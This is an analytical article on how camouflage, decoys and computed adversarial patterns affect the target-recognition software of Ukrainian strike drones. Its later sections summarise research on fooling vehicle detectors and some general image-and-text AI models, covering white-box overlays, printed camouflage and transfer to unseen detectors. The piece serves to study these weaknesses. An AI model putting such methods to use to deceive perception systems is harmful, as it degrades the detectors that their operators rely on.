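Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Modern Ghana that better jamming had pushed drone developers towards autonomy, because jamming can't disconnect a drone that needs no radio link. Starlink reduces the need for autonomy, since it lets an operator watch the road from 250 kilometres away. If Russia cut that satellite link, the Ukrainians would have to rely more on the software, and painting the trucks would become more useful.

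### Would the stripes hide a truck?

Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, thinks the paint may work better than many people realise. He told RFE/RL that it pushes the trucks "out of distribution" for the software, though a person would still recognise them easily.

Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, gave a similar account. He said the stripes "would certainly have an effect" on a detector's performance if its training data didn't include striped trucks, but he didn't say how large the effect would be. RFE/RL suggests that forest-green paint and the letter Z, which Russian forces put on their vehicles, are obvious cues for such software. White stripes break up the green and could cover the Z.

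De Cubber also said that an army doesn't want its detector to generalise too freely, because a detector trained on military buses should not also report school buses. A detector kept narrow for that reason is more likely to score an unusual truck below the threshold, which helps the Russian painters.

Against this, black and white stripes on a dark green truck are extremely conspicuous. Newdick writes that they make sense only where Ukrainians are unlikely to see the vehicle, even through a camera. He adds that developers could train a drone to look for the pattern, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like it.

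Thermal cameras are a second problem for the paint. Branka Marijan of the Canadian research institute Project Ploughshares told Modern Ghana that dazzle paint would offer very little protection against a drone that relied mainly on thermal imaging. Ukrainian drones reportedly carry both thermal and ordinary cameras. Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence institute, was less definite, and wanted to know how the drone combines the images from its cameras and whether the paint reduces the heat the truck gives off. Black paint warms more than white in strong sunlight, so the stripes might show up faintly in a thermal image during the day, but they would hardly show at night.

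Defense Express doubted that the paint would have any effect, except perhaps a psychological one, once an operator had a truck in their sights. The site wrote that an operator with a thermal camera might not even notice the paint, according to Lrytas' *Kariniai sunkvežimiai virsta „zebrais“* (2026), which cites an article in the British newspaper The Telegraph. One of the Russian bloggers who spread the photographs thought the paint was unlikely to affect modern algorithms, but wrote that only combat would show whether it did.

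What the operator is looking at explains much of this disagreement. An operator watching video from one drone may well notice a zebra-striped truck that the software has missed, but an operator with five drones will mostly look at what the software flags.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the software flags 80% of plain trucks but only 30% of striped ones, while an operator watching one drone would notice 30% of plain trucks and 60% of striped ones without help. If their misses are independent, together they find 86% of the plain trucks and 72% of the striped ones, so the paint helps a little. If the operator instead watches five drones and notices only a fifth as many trucks on each, the combined figures fall to 81% for plain trucks and 38% for striped ones, so the paint helps much more.

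The stripes could also make trucks easier to find. If the operator with one drone noticed 90% of striped trucks instead of 60%, the pair would find 93% of them, a higher share than of the plain trucks. All these figures assume a daylight camera.

According to the Economist article that Infobae published in Spanish, software is likely to take over more of the work as drones multiply. Ukraine aims to make 10 million drones this year. If so, future operators are more likely to work like the one with five drones.

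### Dazzle paint on ships

Nearly every report on the trucks mentions the dazzle paint of the First World War. The British navy adopted it in 1917, most famously in designs by the artist Norman Wilkinson. A submarine captain had to aim where a ship would be when the torpedo arrived, which meant estimating the ship's course and speed through a periscope. Wilkinson intended the paint to make the captain misjudge both.

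A Hornet doesn't need that estimate, because it can correct its path until it hits. The trucks' stripes resemble dazzle paint, but they are meant to stop the software from recognising a truck.

It is hard to tell from wartime shipping figures whether dazzle paint protected ships. According to Lovell, Sharman and Meese (2024), in *Dazzle camouflage*, enemy action sank, damaged or captured 1,523 Allied ships in 1916, 3,725 in 1917 and 1,649 in 1918. German submarine activity tripled in 1917, which may explain the rise, and the Allies sailed in escorted convoys from the middle of that year, which may explain the fall.

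The British Admiralty analysed the losses in 1918 and reached no conclusion about dazzle paint, because the painted ships also differed in size and naval practice had changed (Scott-Samuel, Baddeley and colleagues, *Dazzle Camouflage Affects Speed Perception*, 2011). The Americans were more enthusiastic and pointed out that only 1% of their dazzle-painted ships had sunk. *Blodgett's (1919) “Ship camouflage” 105 years on* (Meese and Strong, 2025) notes that nobody compared this figure with the loss rate for unpainted ships.

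In experiments, dazzle has generally done little to fool people. In 1919 Leo Blodgett, a student at MIT, reported that observers of painted model ships misjudged their course by up to about 60 degrees. Meese and Strong reanalysed his data and could attribute only about 7 degrees to the paint. Much of the rest came from a tendency to see ships as sailing parallel to the horizon, whatever their colour. Lovell and colleagues showed 16 people computer images of the liner Mauretania. Wilkinson's actual design for the ship shifted its perceived course by 1 degree more than plain grey did. The researchers' own design, a regular pattern of circles, shifted it by about 10.

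One modern experiment tested dazzle paint against software, which makes it more relevant to the trucks than any evidence from 1917. Lovell and colleagues summarise a 2016 study by Bekers and others, who trained a recognition program on computer models of plain ships and then tested it on two ships in dazzle paint. In simulated bright weather, its accuracy fell from 72% to 56%. In bad weather, the difference between plain and painted ships disappeared. The ships were simulated and the program is now ten years old, so the size of the drop can't be applied to a Hornet. The study supports Humphreys' basic argument and suggests that unfamiliar paint may lower a recogniser's accuracy without making it useless.

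### "We are adapting even faster"

Brave1 said several times, in similar words, that it was adapting to Russian camouflage. Its spokesperson told RFE/RL that the Russians were "continuously testing new camouflage, and we are continuously adapting too", but declined to comment on specifics. On 7 June Brave1 posted on X that the Russians were constantly adapting and that "we are adapting even faster", according to DarikNews' *Русия използва камуфлаж от Първата световна война срещу украинските дронове* (2026). The Economist's article also reports the claim that Ukraine was adapting faster.

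None of these statements mentions anyone retraining a detector on striped trucks. The post on X refers to maintaining the "lethality of our operations", which could just as well mean new routes, better communications or different instructions to operators. Brave1 also has an obvious reason to say that Russian paint doesn't work, since Russian commanders may stop painting their trucks if they believe it.

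The Azov officer was similarly confident two days later, saying his side already had "countermeasures for their countermeasures". He listed the Russian measures as nets over the roads and men with shotguns every 50 metres. He didn't mention paint, but The War Zone's editors linked the passage to their article on the trucks.

Ukraine could certainly have started retraining. Humphreys estimates that this would take thousands of images of vehicles in dazzle paint. By 7 June the public had seen only a handful of photographs, but drone units may have had hours of video. Newdick points out that developers can also train a detector on artificial images. They could paint stripes onto a computer model of a KamAZ truck, place it on a simulated road and produce thousands of pictures in a day. They would then have to test whether a detector trained on those pictures could recognise real trucks.

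Lrytas, again relaying The Telegraph, says that the Hornet's software learned from thousands of hours of video of Russian military equipment. Lrytas doesn't say who labelled the video or how often the developers add to it. In principle, they could add video from the drones themselves, since each one films the road as it flies and sends the video to the operator, and people can label it later.

The operator's choices could speed this up. When he selects a truck that the software hasn't flagged, he marks the kind of example that the next version of the detector needs. But a striped truck that both he and the software miss produces no example, so the examples that are easy to collect will tend to show the more visible trucks.

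A detector needs images of many trucks in different light and weather, so a large number of images may not be enough. Two minutes of video at 30 frames a second contain 3,600 images, seemingly enough to satisfy Humphreys, but they may all show the same truck from nearly the same angle. If the Russians have painted only a few trucks, the necessary variety may not exist yet. According to The Economist's article, striped trucks will enter the training data once they are common, which will solve the problem. Ukraine loses little by missing them while they are rare.

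None of these outlets reports a strike on a striped truck. The paint may work, very few trucks may have it, or Ukrainian units may be withholding videos that would show the painters whether it works. Neither Brave1 nor the Azov officer gave a hit rate, the date of a software update or a comparison of two versions of the software. Their claim to be adapting is plausible but unverified.

Strike totals won't show whether the stripes work, for the same reason that shipping losses didn't show whether dazzle paint worked in 1918. The stripes appeared at the same time as nets, shotguns and traffic restrictions, while Ukraine was sending more units to hunt on the roads. Strike videos also leave out any trucks that escaped detection.

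Analysts could test the stripes by comparing footage of striped and plain trucks on the same roads, filmed from the same height by the same type of camera, and counting how many of each the software flagged before the operator intervened. If the stripes reduced detection as much as in the ship experiment, from 72% to 56%, analysts would need about 140 independent sightings of each kind of truck for an 80% chance of confirming the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Ukrainian units may already have that many recordings of plain trucks, but whether they have enough of striped ones depends on how many trucks the Russians have painted.

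To test the claim that the detector has adapted, developers could run the old and new versions on the same stored video of striped trucks, at thresholds that give the same number of false alarms. They would also need to count false alarms on civilian vehicles, since Marijan warns that aggressive training on one pattern could make a detector flag a company logo. Training the new version only on stripes and then testing it on the trucks painted with swirls would show whether it had learned to detect trucks despite their paint or only to recognise one design.

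Whether one side adapts "faster" is even harder to establish, because we would need to know how long Ukraine's retraining cycle is and how long Russia takes to bring in a new pattern, and neither is public. Humphreys predicts that each paint job will have a "brief shelf life", but the two known patterns don't confirm this, since they appeared almost together. Newdick leaves open how hard it would be for developers to cope with an endless supply of new patterns.

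### Patterned drones and a vehicle under the trees

According to The Economist's article, some Russian drones now have dazzle camouflage too, "presumably" to make them harder for Ukrainian interceptor drones to identify. The article gives no type, date or number. The reasoning is the same as with the trucks, but a drone often appears as a dark shape against a bright sky, and a pattern on its surface may then be barely visible. The pattern would matter more if the interceptor approached from above and saw the drone against the ground.

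Lenta.ru's *Влияние дронов с ИИ на маскировку в зоне СВО оценили* (2026) claimed on 20 August that Russian drones with AI could now find Ukrainian vehicles hidden under trees. Its only source was the Telegram channel Military Chronicle, which had commented on footage of one strike. The video showed the destruction of a Ukrainian Humvee that carried a rocket launcher and stood under trees.

According to the channel, the software no longer needs the full outline of a vehicle. It can combine weaker signs, such as a straight edge, a recognisable part, movement, or a change between frames. Software could plausibly find a partly hidden vehicle this way, because leaves rarely cover everything and a moving object stands out from a still background even when little of it is visible.

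But footage of one destroyed vehicle is very weak evidence that this happened. A human operator could have spotted the Humvee, or another drone could have followed it to its hiding place and passed on the position. Even if the software did find it, one success doesn't show how many vehicles it failed to detect or how many empty patches of woodland it reported as targets. Lenta.ru gives no test, no figures and no earlier version of the software for comparison, so the word "learned" in its headline rests only on the channel's interpretation of a video.

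## Decoy weapons and the attempt to tell them from real ones

In November 2026, pictures appeared of pickup trucks beside roads in occupied Ukraine, with uniformed mannequins standing next to mock machine guns. The dummies imitate the mobile gun crews that Russia had posted along its supply roads to shoot at drones, according to UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories*. The Ukrainian channel Exilenova+, which published a 12-second video of such positions, suspected that they were meant to mislead drones that recognise targets by themselves, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Russische Truppen sollen KI-Drohnen mit Puppen in Uniform täuschen*. UNN says there is no reliable data on whether the dummies work.

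Decoys such as mannequins and inflatable tanks are useful only if the software reports them, whereas stripes protect a truck by preventing detection. When the software reports a decoy, it is working as trained, but the object it has found isn't worth attacking with a drone.

When a detector can't tell replicas from real launchers, improving its detection rate increases the number of missiles wasted on replicas. Suppose an army has 10 real launchers and 40 good replicas in the field. A detector that finds half of everything shaped like a launcher reports 5 real ones and 20 replicas. If its detection rate rises to 90%, it reports 9 real ones and 36 replicas. Precision stays at 20%, and an enemy who fires one missile at every report now wastes 36 missiles instead of 20. Changing the confidence threshold doesn't help as long as the replicas score as high as the real launchers.

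Training a detector to see through camouflage may also let cruder decoys fool it. If it has learned to recognise a half-hidden vehicle from a straight edge and a wheel, a replica may need little more than those two features.

Retraining also requires correct labels, which are hard to get for decoys. A person can recognize a striped truck in a picture, but can't tell a really good replica from the real thing by looking. The label has to come from another source, such as a captured position or the result of a strike. *Attacking Fielded Forces* (Haun, 2019) describes how American pilots over Kosovo got each label by dropping at least one bomb on the target. If the target disappeared when they hit it, it had probably been a decoy.

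### Kosovo, 1999

NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 to stop its campaign against the Albanian population of Kosovo. Haun flew 28 missions there in an A-10 attack aircraft, mostly above 10,000 feet to avoid guns and shoulder-fired missiles, and searched for targets with binoculars. Serbian troops set out tanks made of milk-carton material. They also used a fake bridge of plastic sheeting and mock weapons made from logs and lorry wheels, according to *Nato hits were only a tenth of those claimed* (Dejevsky, 2000). NATO used no recognition software, so the case shows how decoys affect trained people.

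The number of bombs that fell on decoys depends on the number that fell on real vehicles, which the two sides never agreed on. *True Blue* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2000) gives the competing counts of Yugoslav losses.

| Source of the count | Tanks and self-propelled guns | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
| Serbian military, June 1999 | 13 | 6 | 27 |
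| NATO, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| Newsweek, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |

NATO's September figure came from a review of 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns. *Doubts still linger over Nato's war evidence* (Castle, 1999) gives the breakdown. Investigators found 26 wrecks on site and accepted another 67 strikes on other evidence. They attributed 19 to double reporting and 9 to decoys, and could not confirm the remaining 60. Decoys account for at least 5% of the claims, or 38% if every unconfirmed strike hit a decoy. Across all types of target, *True Blue* counts 25 decoys among 1,102 validated strikes, about 2%.

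Both figures could be too low because NATO required only the pilot's report and one other source to validate a strike, and cockpit video counted as that source. Video can show that a bomb hit something that looked like a tank, but not whether it was a real tank or a good decoy.

Rebecca Grant, who had been a consultant to the US Air Force on the campaign, argues in *True Blue* that the investigators found so few wrecks because the Yugoslavs had taken them away, using about a hundred heavy transporters. *Disjointed War*, a RAND study for the US Army, disagrees on nearly every point. It says that Yugoslavia had few such transporters and that the team that inspected the sites found no drag marks, although NATO had told the press about tracks left by tanks being dragged away. Yugoslavia's declared stock of tanks fell by only 9 that year, from 1,025 to 1,016, but the RAND study warns that the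 declaration may be false and that stocks change for other reasons.

According to a letter to Air & Space Forces Magazine defending Newsweek's count, NATO sent 956 munitions against the tanks it claimed to have hit, and its analysts reached 93 only by reclassifying 16 repeat hits as separate ones. The Army and the Air Force both had a stake in the true count because it was evidence on whether aircraft can defeat an army without ground troops.

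The missing wrecks don't prove that NATO mostly bombed dummies, though they have helped spread that story. The RAND study points out that some bombs will have missed and that crews could have repaired lightly damaged vehicles on the spot. NATO's own review rejected twice as many claims for double reporting as for decoys.

### Wooden launchers and inflatable jets

In the summer of 2022 Ukraine had 16 American HIMARS rocket launchers at the front, according to The War Zone's *Ukraine Situation Report*. Russia badly wanted to destroy them, so Ukraine built wooden replicas as decoys. Ukrinform's *Ukrainian forces using dummy HIMARS to lure Russian missiles* reports that Russian drones detected the replicas and transmitted their positions to ships in the Black Sea, which fired Kalibr cruise missiles at the decoys. After a few weeks the replicas had drawn at least 10 missiles, and Ukraine decided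 to make more.

Several outlets carried that number, but all took it from one Washington Post article, which cited one anonymous Ukrainian official. A US diplomat quoted by Promote Ukraine offered some indirect support, saying that Russia had "claimed to have hit more HIMARS than we have even sent". Destroyed replicas would explain part of that excess, a point The Kyiv Independent relays, but so would exaggeration. Ukraine also had a reason to publicise its success, because a Russian commander who has read about wooden launchers may hesitate before firing at a real one.

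The Ukrainian steel company Metinvest said in August 2023 that it had delivered 250 replicas of guns and radars, according to Berliner Zeitung. In July 2024 the head of Ukraine's air force, Mykola Oleshchuk, said that Russian missiles had struck dummy Patriot air-defence systems and dummy aircraft.

Russia buys replicas too, many of them inflatable and made in China. TechRadar's *Russia is turning to Chinese-made inflatable tanks, jets and fake airfields* summarises an investigation by The Telegraph that found replica aircraft on sale for several hundred dollars. The investigation also found that Russia had imported at least $121.8 million of goods from China in the customs category that includes such replicas. That category also covers camping and sports equipment, so the figure is very weak evidence of how many decoys Russia has.

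### Heat, radar, tracks and time

A camera that records only shape and colour gives an analyst little evidence for telling a good replica from a real weapon, so armies look for other differences. Decoy makers have ways to counter most of these.

Heat is the most obvious difference between a real tank and a decoy. A tank that has just been driven has a hot engine and warm running gear, which a wooden decoy lacks. In Kosovo, Serbian troops put containers of water inside some decoys for the sun to warm. Chinese firms now sell inflatable tanks with heating pads, according to Portal Obronny's *Chińskie dmuchane atrapy na froncie na Ukrainie*.

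Manufacturers say these decoys imitate a vehicle's heat, but the press reports cite no independent test. A heating pad can warm roughly the right place. It is harder to copy how a vehicle's temperature changes, because forty tonnes of steel cool slowly after sunset, while fabric cools almost at once. Two thermal images taken hours apart may therefore reveal a decoy that a single image doesn't.

The second difference is that wood and fabric reflect much less radar than a metal hull does. A decoy maker can add a metal coating or a corner reflector, the small metal shape that disrupted the radar detector in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. That makes the replica bright enough, but a detailed radar image of a real vehicle shows many bright points in a particular arrangement, while a single reflector produces only one. The advertised "radio-frequency signatures" might mean a stronger echo or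 an imitation of the vehicle's own transmissions. An air-defence radar that never transmits looks suspicious to anyone listening for it, though real crews also switch their radars off to hide.

Looking for tracks on the ground is an easy way to check for decoys, since two people can carry an inflatable tank into a field without leaving ruts. But tracks show only that a vehicle was once there. On 12 May 1999, Haun saw mud tracks leading from freshly dug tank positions to a metal barn near the village of Viti. Intelligence had placed tanks in the area, and the day before, other A-10s had attacked a similar building where a drone had seen vehicles hidden. He marked the barn with two bombs, and two Turkish F-16s followed. For over a decade he believed he had destroyed tanks. When he visited in 2010, the owner's family told him that the tracks had been real but that the Serbs had moved out the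 day before the attack. The barn had held a tractor, a car and 60 sheep, and two people were in the attached house.

Nobody had tried to deceive Haun that day, but a crew could do so by driving a real tank up to a replica and away again.

Behaviour over several days should be the hardest thing for a decoy to fake, because real launchers move, fire, refuel and receive visitors. However, the Yugoslavs reportedly used real launches to make their decoys convincing. An unnamed official in Belgrade told Fisk (1999), in *Liberation Of Kosovo*, that crews fired their missiles and then put mock-ups in place of the launchers. The official said that NATO needed at least 12 hours to find and bomb a firing point, so the crews moved every 12 hours.

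Watching longer would have exposed the mock-up but given the real launcher more time to get away. Haun found that intelligence more than six hours old was unlikely to lead to a successful strike. So the target has often moved before the most reliable cue can be collected.

Software can combine the cues, but each extra check it requires makes it miss more real targets. Suppose a replica passes each of three independent checks (heat, radar and movement) half the time, while a real launcher passes each one 90% of the time. Software that requires all three would accept only about 13% of replicas, but it would also reject 27% of real launchers.

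### What a test of the software would need

*Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), the nearest recent experiment, concerns camouflage rather than decoys. It tests detectors that must identify the exact type of a military vehicle after its appearance has changed. The researchers had only 24 training images for each of 15 vehicle classes. For the test, they collected web pictures of seven types, including the T-90 and the Leopard 2, under foliage, netting or multispectral camouflage. Most of the pictures were close-ups taken from the ground, so the vehicle was easy to find and the difficulty was telling similar types apart.

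The dataset has no class for replicas, so even a detector that scored perfectly on it would presumably label a good inflatable T-90 as a real one.

To test whether software can reject decoys, researchers would need pictures of real and fake vehicles of the same type, taken in the same places from drone altitude, and preferably in infrared as well. If all the real tanks stood in mud and all the inflatable ones on a manufacturer's lawn, the software could score well by recognising the lawn. The test would also be more informative if it included replicas from a manufacturer missing from the training data, since the software might have learned to recognise only one company's seams.

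Artificial images help less with decoys than with stripes. An image generator can put a net over a tank, and a person can check that the result looks right. But a generated decoy may not differ from the real weapon in the ways an actual decoy does, and the software is supposed to learn those differences.

None of the reports on the wooden launchers, the Chinese inflatables or the mannequins describes an AI system that has learned to reject decoys, either in service or in a trial. There is no public evidence that anyone has such a system, but armies have good reason to keep one secret, so its absence from the press is only weak evidence that nobody does.

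### When a decoy pays for itself

The usual argument for decoys compares prices. Portal Obronny compares a replica costing a few hundred dollars with a missile costing tens or hundreds of thousands. If the replica costs $500 and the missile $100,000, an army breaks even when one replica in 200 draws a missile. Against a Hornet drone costing about $5,000, one replica in 10 would have to draw a drone. Cheap strike drones therefore weaken the case for decoys, and they can also fly close enough for an operator to check the target again.

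Price comparisons do not account for how scarce weapons are. General John Jumper, who commanded US air forces in Europe, said after Kosovo that his forces had "plenty of bombs for decoys". Pilots attacked whatever looked like a target because circling to check would have exposed them to enemy fire. Haun defends this as sensible when targets are rare and bombs are plentiful, but he thinks decoys could matter more in a war fought with a limited stock of precision weapons.

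A decoy can also succeed without drawing any fire. El Español's *Cazas de combate y tanques hinchables "low cost"* (2026) notes that replicas force Ukraine to spend intelligence resources on verifying each target. If ruling out each replica takes 20 minutes of drone flight, thirty replicas use up ten hours.

Whether to check first or simply fire depends on how many real targets escape during the check. Let *p* be the share of reported objects that are real, *m* the cost of a missile, *V* the value of destroying a real target, *v* the cost of a check and *q* the share of real targets that leave before it is finished. If checks and missiles never fail, checking first is the better policy when

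(1 − *p*)*m* > *v* + *pq*(*V* − *m*).

The left side is the money saved by not firing missiles at decoys. The right side is the cost of checking plus the loss from targets that escape. In an invented example, a missile costs $1 million, a launcher is worth $5 million to the side attacking it, a check costs $20,000 and half the reported objects are real. Checking is worthwhile only if fewer than 24% of the launchers escape during the check. If only one object in five is real, checking is worthwhile unless almost all the launchers escape.

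As decoys multiply, the enemy has more reason to check every target instead of firing at all of them, which gives real launchers more time to leave. Software that could reject decoys quickly would reduce this advantage by making *v* and *q* smaller. But the launchers' owners could respond by making real launchers look like replicas, and any launcher the software dismissed would be safe until somebody looked again.

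## Computed patterns and the detectors retrained against them

The painters of the striped trucks had to guess which marks would confuse a drone's software. A computer can search for such marks systematically by testing them on a detector, and the result is called an adversarial pattern. Researchers have published many more measurements of these patterns than of stripes, but few of those measurements show how well the patterns work after a detector has been retrained against them.

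### Training in reverse

To train a detector, a program works out whether slightly raising or lowering each of the network's parameters would reduce the error, then adjusts them all a little. To compute an adversarial pattern, the attacker leaves the parameters alone and applies the same arithmetic to the pattern's colours, so that each small change lowers the detector's score for "truck". Van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf describe their attack in *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* as the training process run backwards.

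A detector is easy to fool in a single photograph. In *Developing Imperceptible Adversarial Patches to Camouflage Military Assets*, Wise and Plested (2022) computed a separate patch for each of five photographs of aircraft. The patches lowered the detector's mAP on those photographs from almost 100% to 7%, while a plain white patch lowered it only to 69%. But an aircraft can't change its paint for each photograph taken of it.

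A pattern for a real vehicle has to work from many directions, so the attacker minimises an average:

best pattern = arg min over *P* of E[ *s*( *R*(*P*, *v*, *d*, *l*) ) ]

*R* is the picture of a vehicle painted with pattern *P*, from viewpoint *v*, at distance *d* and in light *l*. The detector's score for the vehicle in that picture is *s*, and E is the average over the viewpoints, distances and kinds of light the attacker expects. Wise and Plested quote a similar formula for a patch that produces a chosen wrong label. The pattern with the best average can still fail from some angles, and it is the best only for the detector that supplied *s*.

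Researchers therefore distinguish attacks by what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model itself, according to Yan and Yin's 2025 survey, *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*. In a black-box attack, the model is hidden, and one option is to compute the pattern on a different detector and hope it also works on the hidden one.

Armies don't publish their detectors, so black-box results are usually the better guide to how a pattern would perform in a war. But van Lier and colleagues list several ways to get hold of a model, including theft, an insider at a partner organisation and reverse engineering of captured hardware. An enemy could, for example, copy the model from a drone that crashes with its software intact.

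### An upper limit from the Netherlands

A 2024 experiment by van Lier and his colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research institute, shows what an attacker could achieve with complete knowledge of the detector and control of the camera, which is more than any paint could achieve.

The researchers used an American collection of videos in which nine vehicles, including a T-72 tank and a pickup truck, drive in circles at set distances from the cameras. They trained YOLOv3, a widely used detector from 2018, to find the vehicles, then computed one faint overlay for the entire camera frame. The overlay changes each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, so an untrained viewer would probably not notice it. To use it, an attacker would have to break into the camera or its video stream.

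Van Lier and colleagues computed one overlay from daytime infrared video of vehicles at 1,500 metres and tested it at seven other ranges between 1,000 and 4,500 metres. The detector's average mAP fell from 55% to 7%. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect, so the computed arrangement caused the drop. The abstract gives a median reduction of more than 95% across the ranges, but the detailed results give a median of 90% and a mean of 89%.

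In another test, they computed the overlay on two vehicle types and applied it to the other seven. mAP fell from 62% to 2% in infrared daytime video and from 70% to 19% in visible light.

The overlays worked much less well on a different camera. Each kind of video (visible light, infrared by day and infrared by night) had its own trained copy of YOLOv3, and an overlay computed for one kind reduced mAP by only 2% to 42% on another. Even an attacker who controls every pixel can therefore lose most of the effect if the defender switches to another camera and its detector. The visible colours of a pattern on a truck may also hardly show in infrared.

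### From simulated cars to printed ones

The RAUCA experiments at the Harbin Institute of Technology come closer to camouflage, because the pattern covers a vehicle's surface and the researchers printed it. In the first paper, *RAUCA*, Zhou, Lyu and colleagues (2024) computed a pattern for an Audi electric car in a driving simulator, using only the YOLOv3 detector. They varied the viewpoint, the distance, the height of the sun and the density of the fog. They then tested the pattern on YOLOv3 and five other detectors.

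For the physical test, they stuck the printed pattern onto a 1:12 scale model of the car, roughly 40 centimetres long. They took 432 photographs in different light and another 120 in fog from a smoke machine. Zhou, Lyu and colleagues (2024) improved the pattern in an extended version of the paper, *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors*, and ran all six detectors on the photographs of the printed models.

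| Test | AP on the known detector (YOLOv3) | Mean AP on five unseen detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, first paper, simulation | 70% → 30% | 80% → 43% |
| Zhou and colleagues, first paper, printed models | 77% → 20% | not reported |
| Zhou and colleagues, extended version, simulation | 65% → 1% | 77% → 10% |
| Zhou and colleagues, extended version, printed models | 86% → 30% | 94% → 48% |

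The patterns transferred well to the unseen detectors, which lost almost as much accuracy as the known one in the first simulation. An attacker without the enemy's software could therefore still reduce its accuracy considerably, at least if it resembles the public detectors in the test. All six detectors were trained on the same public collection of photographs, COCO, which may have helped the patterns transfer. A military detector trained on drone video of trucks could have quite different weaknesses.

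The improved pattern was much less effective when printed. In simulation, the unseen detectors had an AP of 10%, but on photographs of the printed models their AP was 48%. The gain over the earlier pattern also shrank. In simulated weather not used to compute either pattern, the average AP over all six detectors was 17% with the old pattern and 8% with the new one. On the printed models, the averages were 48% and 45%.

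The first paper seems to show the opposite, since its printed pattern did better against YOLOv3 than its simulated one. Zhou and colleagues suspect that they happened to photograph the model cars from angles where the attack works well. This possibility is a reason to be careful with all the printed results. Photographs of a toy car taken from nearby also don't include the mud, faded ink and hazy air that would affect how a truck looks from a drone.

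In the first paper, random paint lowered the mean AP on the five unseen detectors from 80% to 67%, about a third of the drop that the computed pattern caused. Random paint is a rough stand-in for paint applied by eye, since neither is fitted to a detector. If the comparison carries over to trucks, hand-painted stripes would provide only part of the benefit of a computed pattern, but they could be designed without a detector.

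### Patterns in military colours

Many computed patterns are garish, so a sentry might spot a soldier whom the software misses. Three papers from 2026 describe attempts to avoid this.

*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, starts with fixed sets of camouflage colours for settings such as forest, desert or night. The pattern consists of angular patches, which the computation can move but not recolour. The researchers compared each result with random patches in the same colours, which removes the effect of unfamiliar clothing.

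On computer-generated people wearing the pattern, the detector's AP fell most with the night colours, from 70% to 26%. On ordinary photographs, with the pattern pasted over part of each person, AP was only 2 to 7 points lower than with random patches. The two tests differ in more than realism, because the pasted pattern covered less of the body and also hid edges that the detector might have used. But the large drop occurred only on rendered people, and the researchers did not print the pattern.

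The patterns, computed on one version of the YOLO detector, lowered AP by an average of 37 points when tested on versions 9 to 12. The drop ranged from 18 points on the most robust model to 51 on the least robust. These models all belong to one family, so this is a weaker test of transfer than the RAUCA papers' test on six detectors.

Repainting the patches in another of the colour sets cancelled the effect almost completely. An army moving a unit from woodland to desert would therefore have to compute a new pattern rather than recolour the old one. Changing only one colour often weakened the effect less, although in one case it raised AP by about 17 points. The study does not test the effect of dust and sunlight, which change all the colours of a uniform together.

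Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VFACamou*, also computed clothing patterns in military colours, this time to hide people from drones. In simulation, the detector used to compute the pattern missed the wearer 93% of the time, and seven other detectors did so between 40% and 96% of the time. When they computed the pattern using YOLOv8 instead, YOLOv9 missed the wearer only 14% of the time, although the two detectors have similar names and purposes. An attacker who can't test a pattern on the enemy's detector therefore has little idea how well the pattern will work.

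The team printed a shirt and trousers and filmed one person in them from a drone. They report that the clothes remained effective, but give the results only as a chart. They had computed the pattern in a simulation where the camera pointed between 2 and 18 degrees below horizontal. A drone flying at 200 metres, like the Hornets over the road to Crimea, would view anyone within about 600 metres at a steeper angle than that.

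The abstract also claims that the clothes reduce detection by people. The paper supports this with a rise from 64% to 75% in a score for how closely the colours match their surroundings. It reports no test in which anyone looked for the wearer.

### Vehicles restyled to match their surroundings

Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, went further in hiding the attack from people. The team, from Carnegie Mellon University, the US Army Research Laboratory and Florida State University, used an image generator to restyle vehicles in real photographs. One version copies the vehicle's immediate surroundings. The other copies something typical of the scene, so cars in a car park are made to look like trees.

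On aerial photographs from New Zealand, the average precision (AP) of the detector used to make the edits fell from 98% to 18% when vehicles were edited to match their immediate surroundings, and to 28% when they were edited to match the whole scene. The edits also worked against three detectors that had not been used to make them, reducing their AP from 95–98% to 19–34%. The team then asked general-purpose AI models that accept images and text whether there was a vehicle in the image, and the models' accuracy fell from 96% to 11%. Replacing a specialised detector with a newer general model would therefore not obviously solve the problem.

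The program edits each photograph separately, however, and a moving truck can't be repainted for every photograph. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't model the vehicle's three-dimensional shape or how it looks from other viewpoints. Their physical test projected the edited image onto small 3D-printed models. Detection confidence clearly fell, but a projected image, unlike paint, can be changed at any moment.

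In the human study, participants chose which of three methods best matched a reference area. They picked the team's method 53% of the time for immediate surroundings and 85% for the scene. These results measure how well the styles match, not how hard the car is to see.

Whether people would miss the vehicle also matters to the defender, because retraining works best on targets that a person can still see. If the edit blends the vehicle into the grass, the attack is closer to concealment.

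### Finding the pattern instead of the vehicle

A defender might also run a patch finder alongside the vehicle detector and treat every patch as a probable vehicle. *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* (Van Etten, 2022), a study from IQT Labs, part of an American non-profit that invests in technology for intelligence agencies, examined whether software could find the patches.

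Van Etten's first test in *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage* used ten patches from two earlier papers, some meant to hide people and others aircraft. He pasted them onto satellite images at random sizes and positions and trained a detector to recognise them. On 1,029 separate test images, the detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.999 out of 1. But the test images contained the same ten patches as the training images, so the score shows only that the detector can recognise patches it was trained on.

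In a second, harder test, Van Etten trained a detector to find buses, cars, trucks and vans in drone photographs taken from many heights and angles. Most labelled objects in the collection are small, with a median size of 34 pixels. The detector's mean F1 was 0.55 before any attack, with cars the easiest to find (0.72) and trucks the hardest (0.43).

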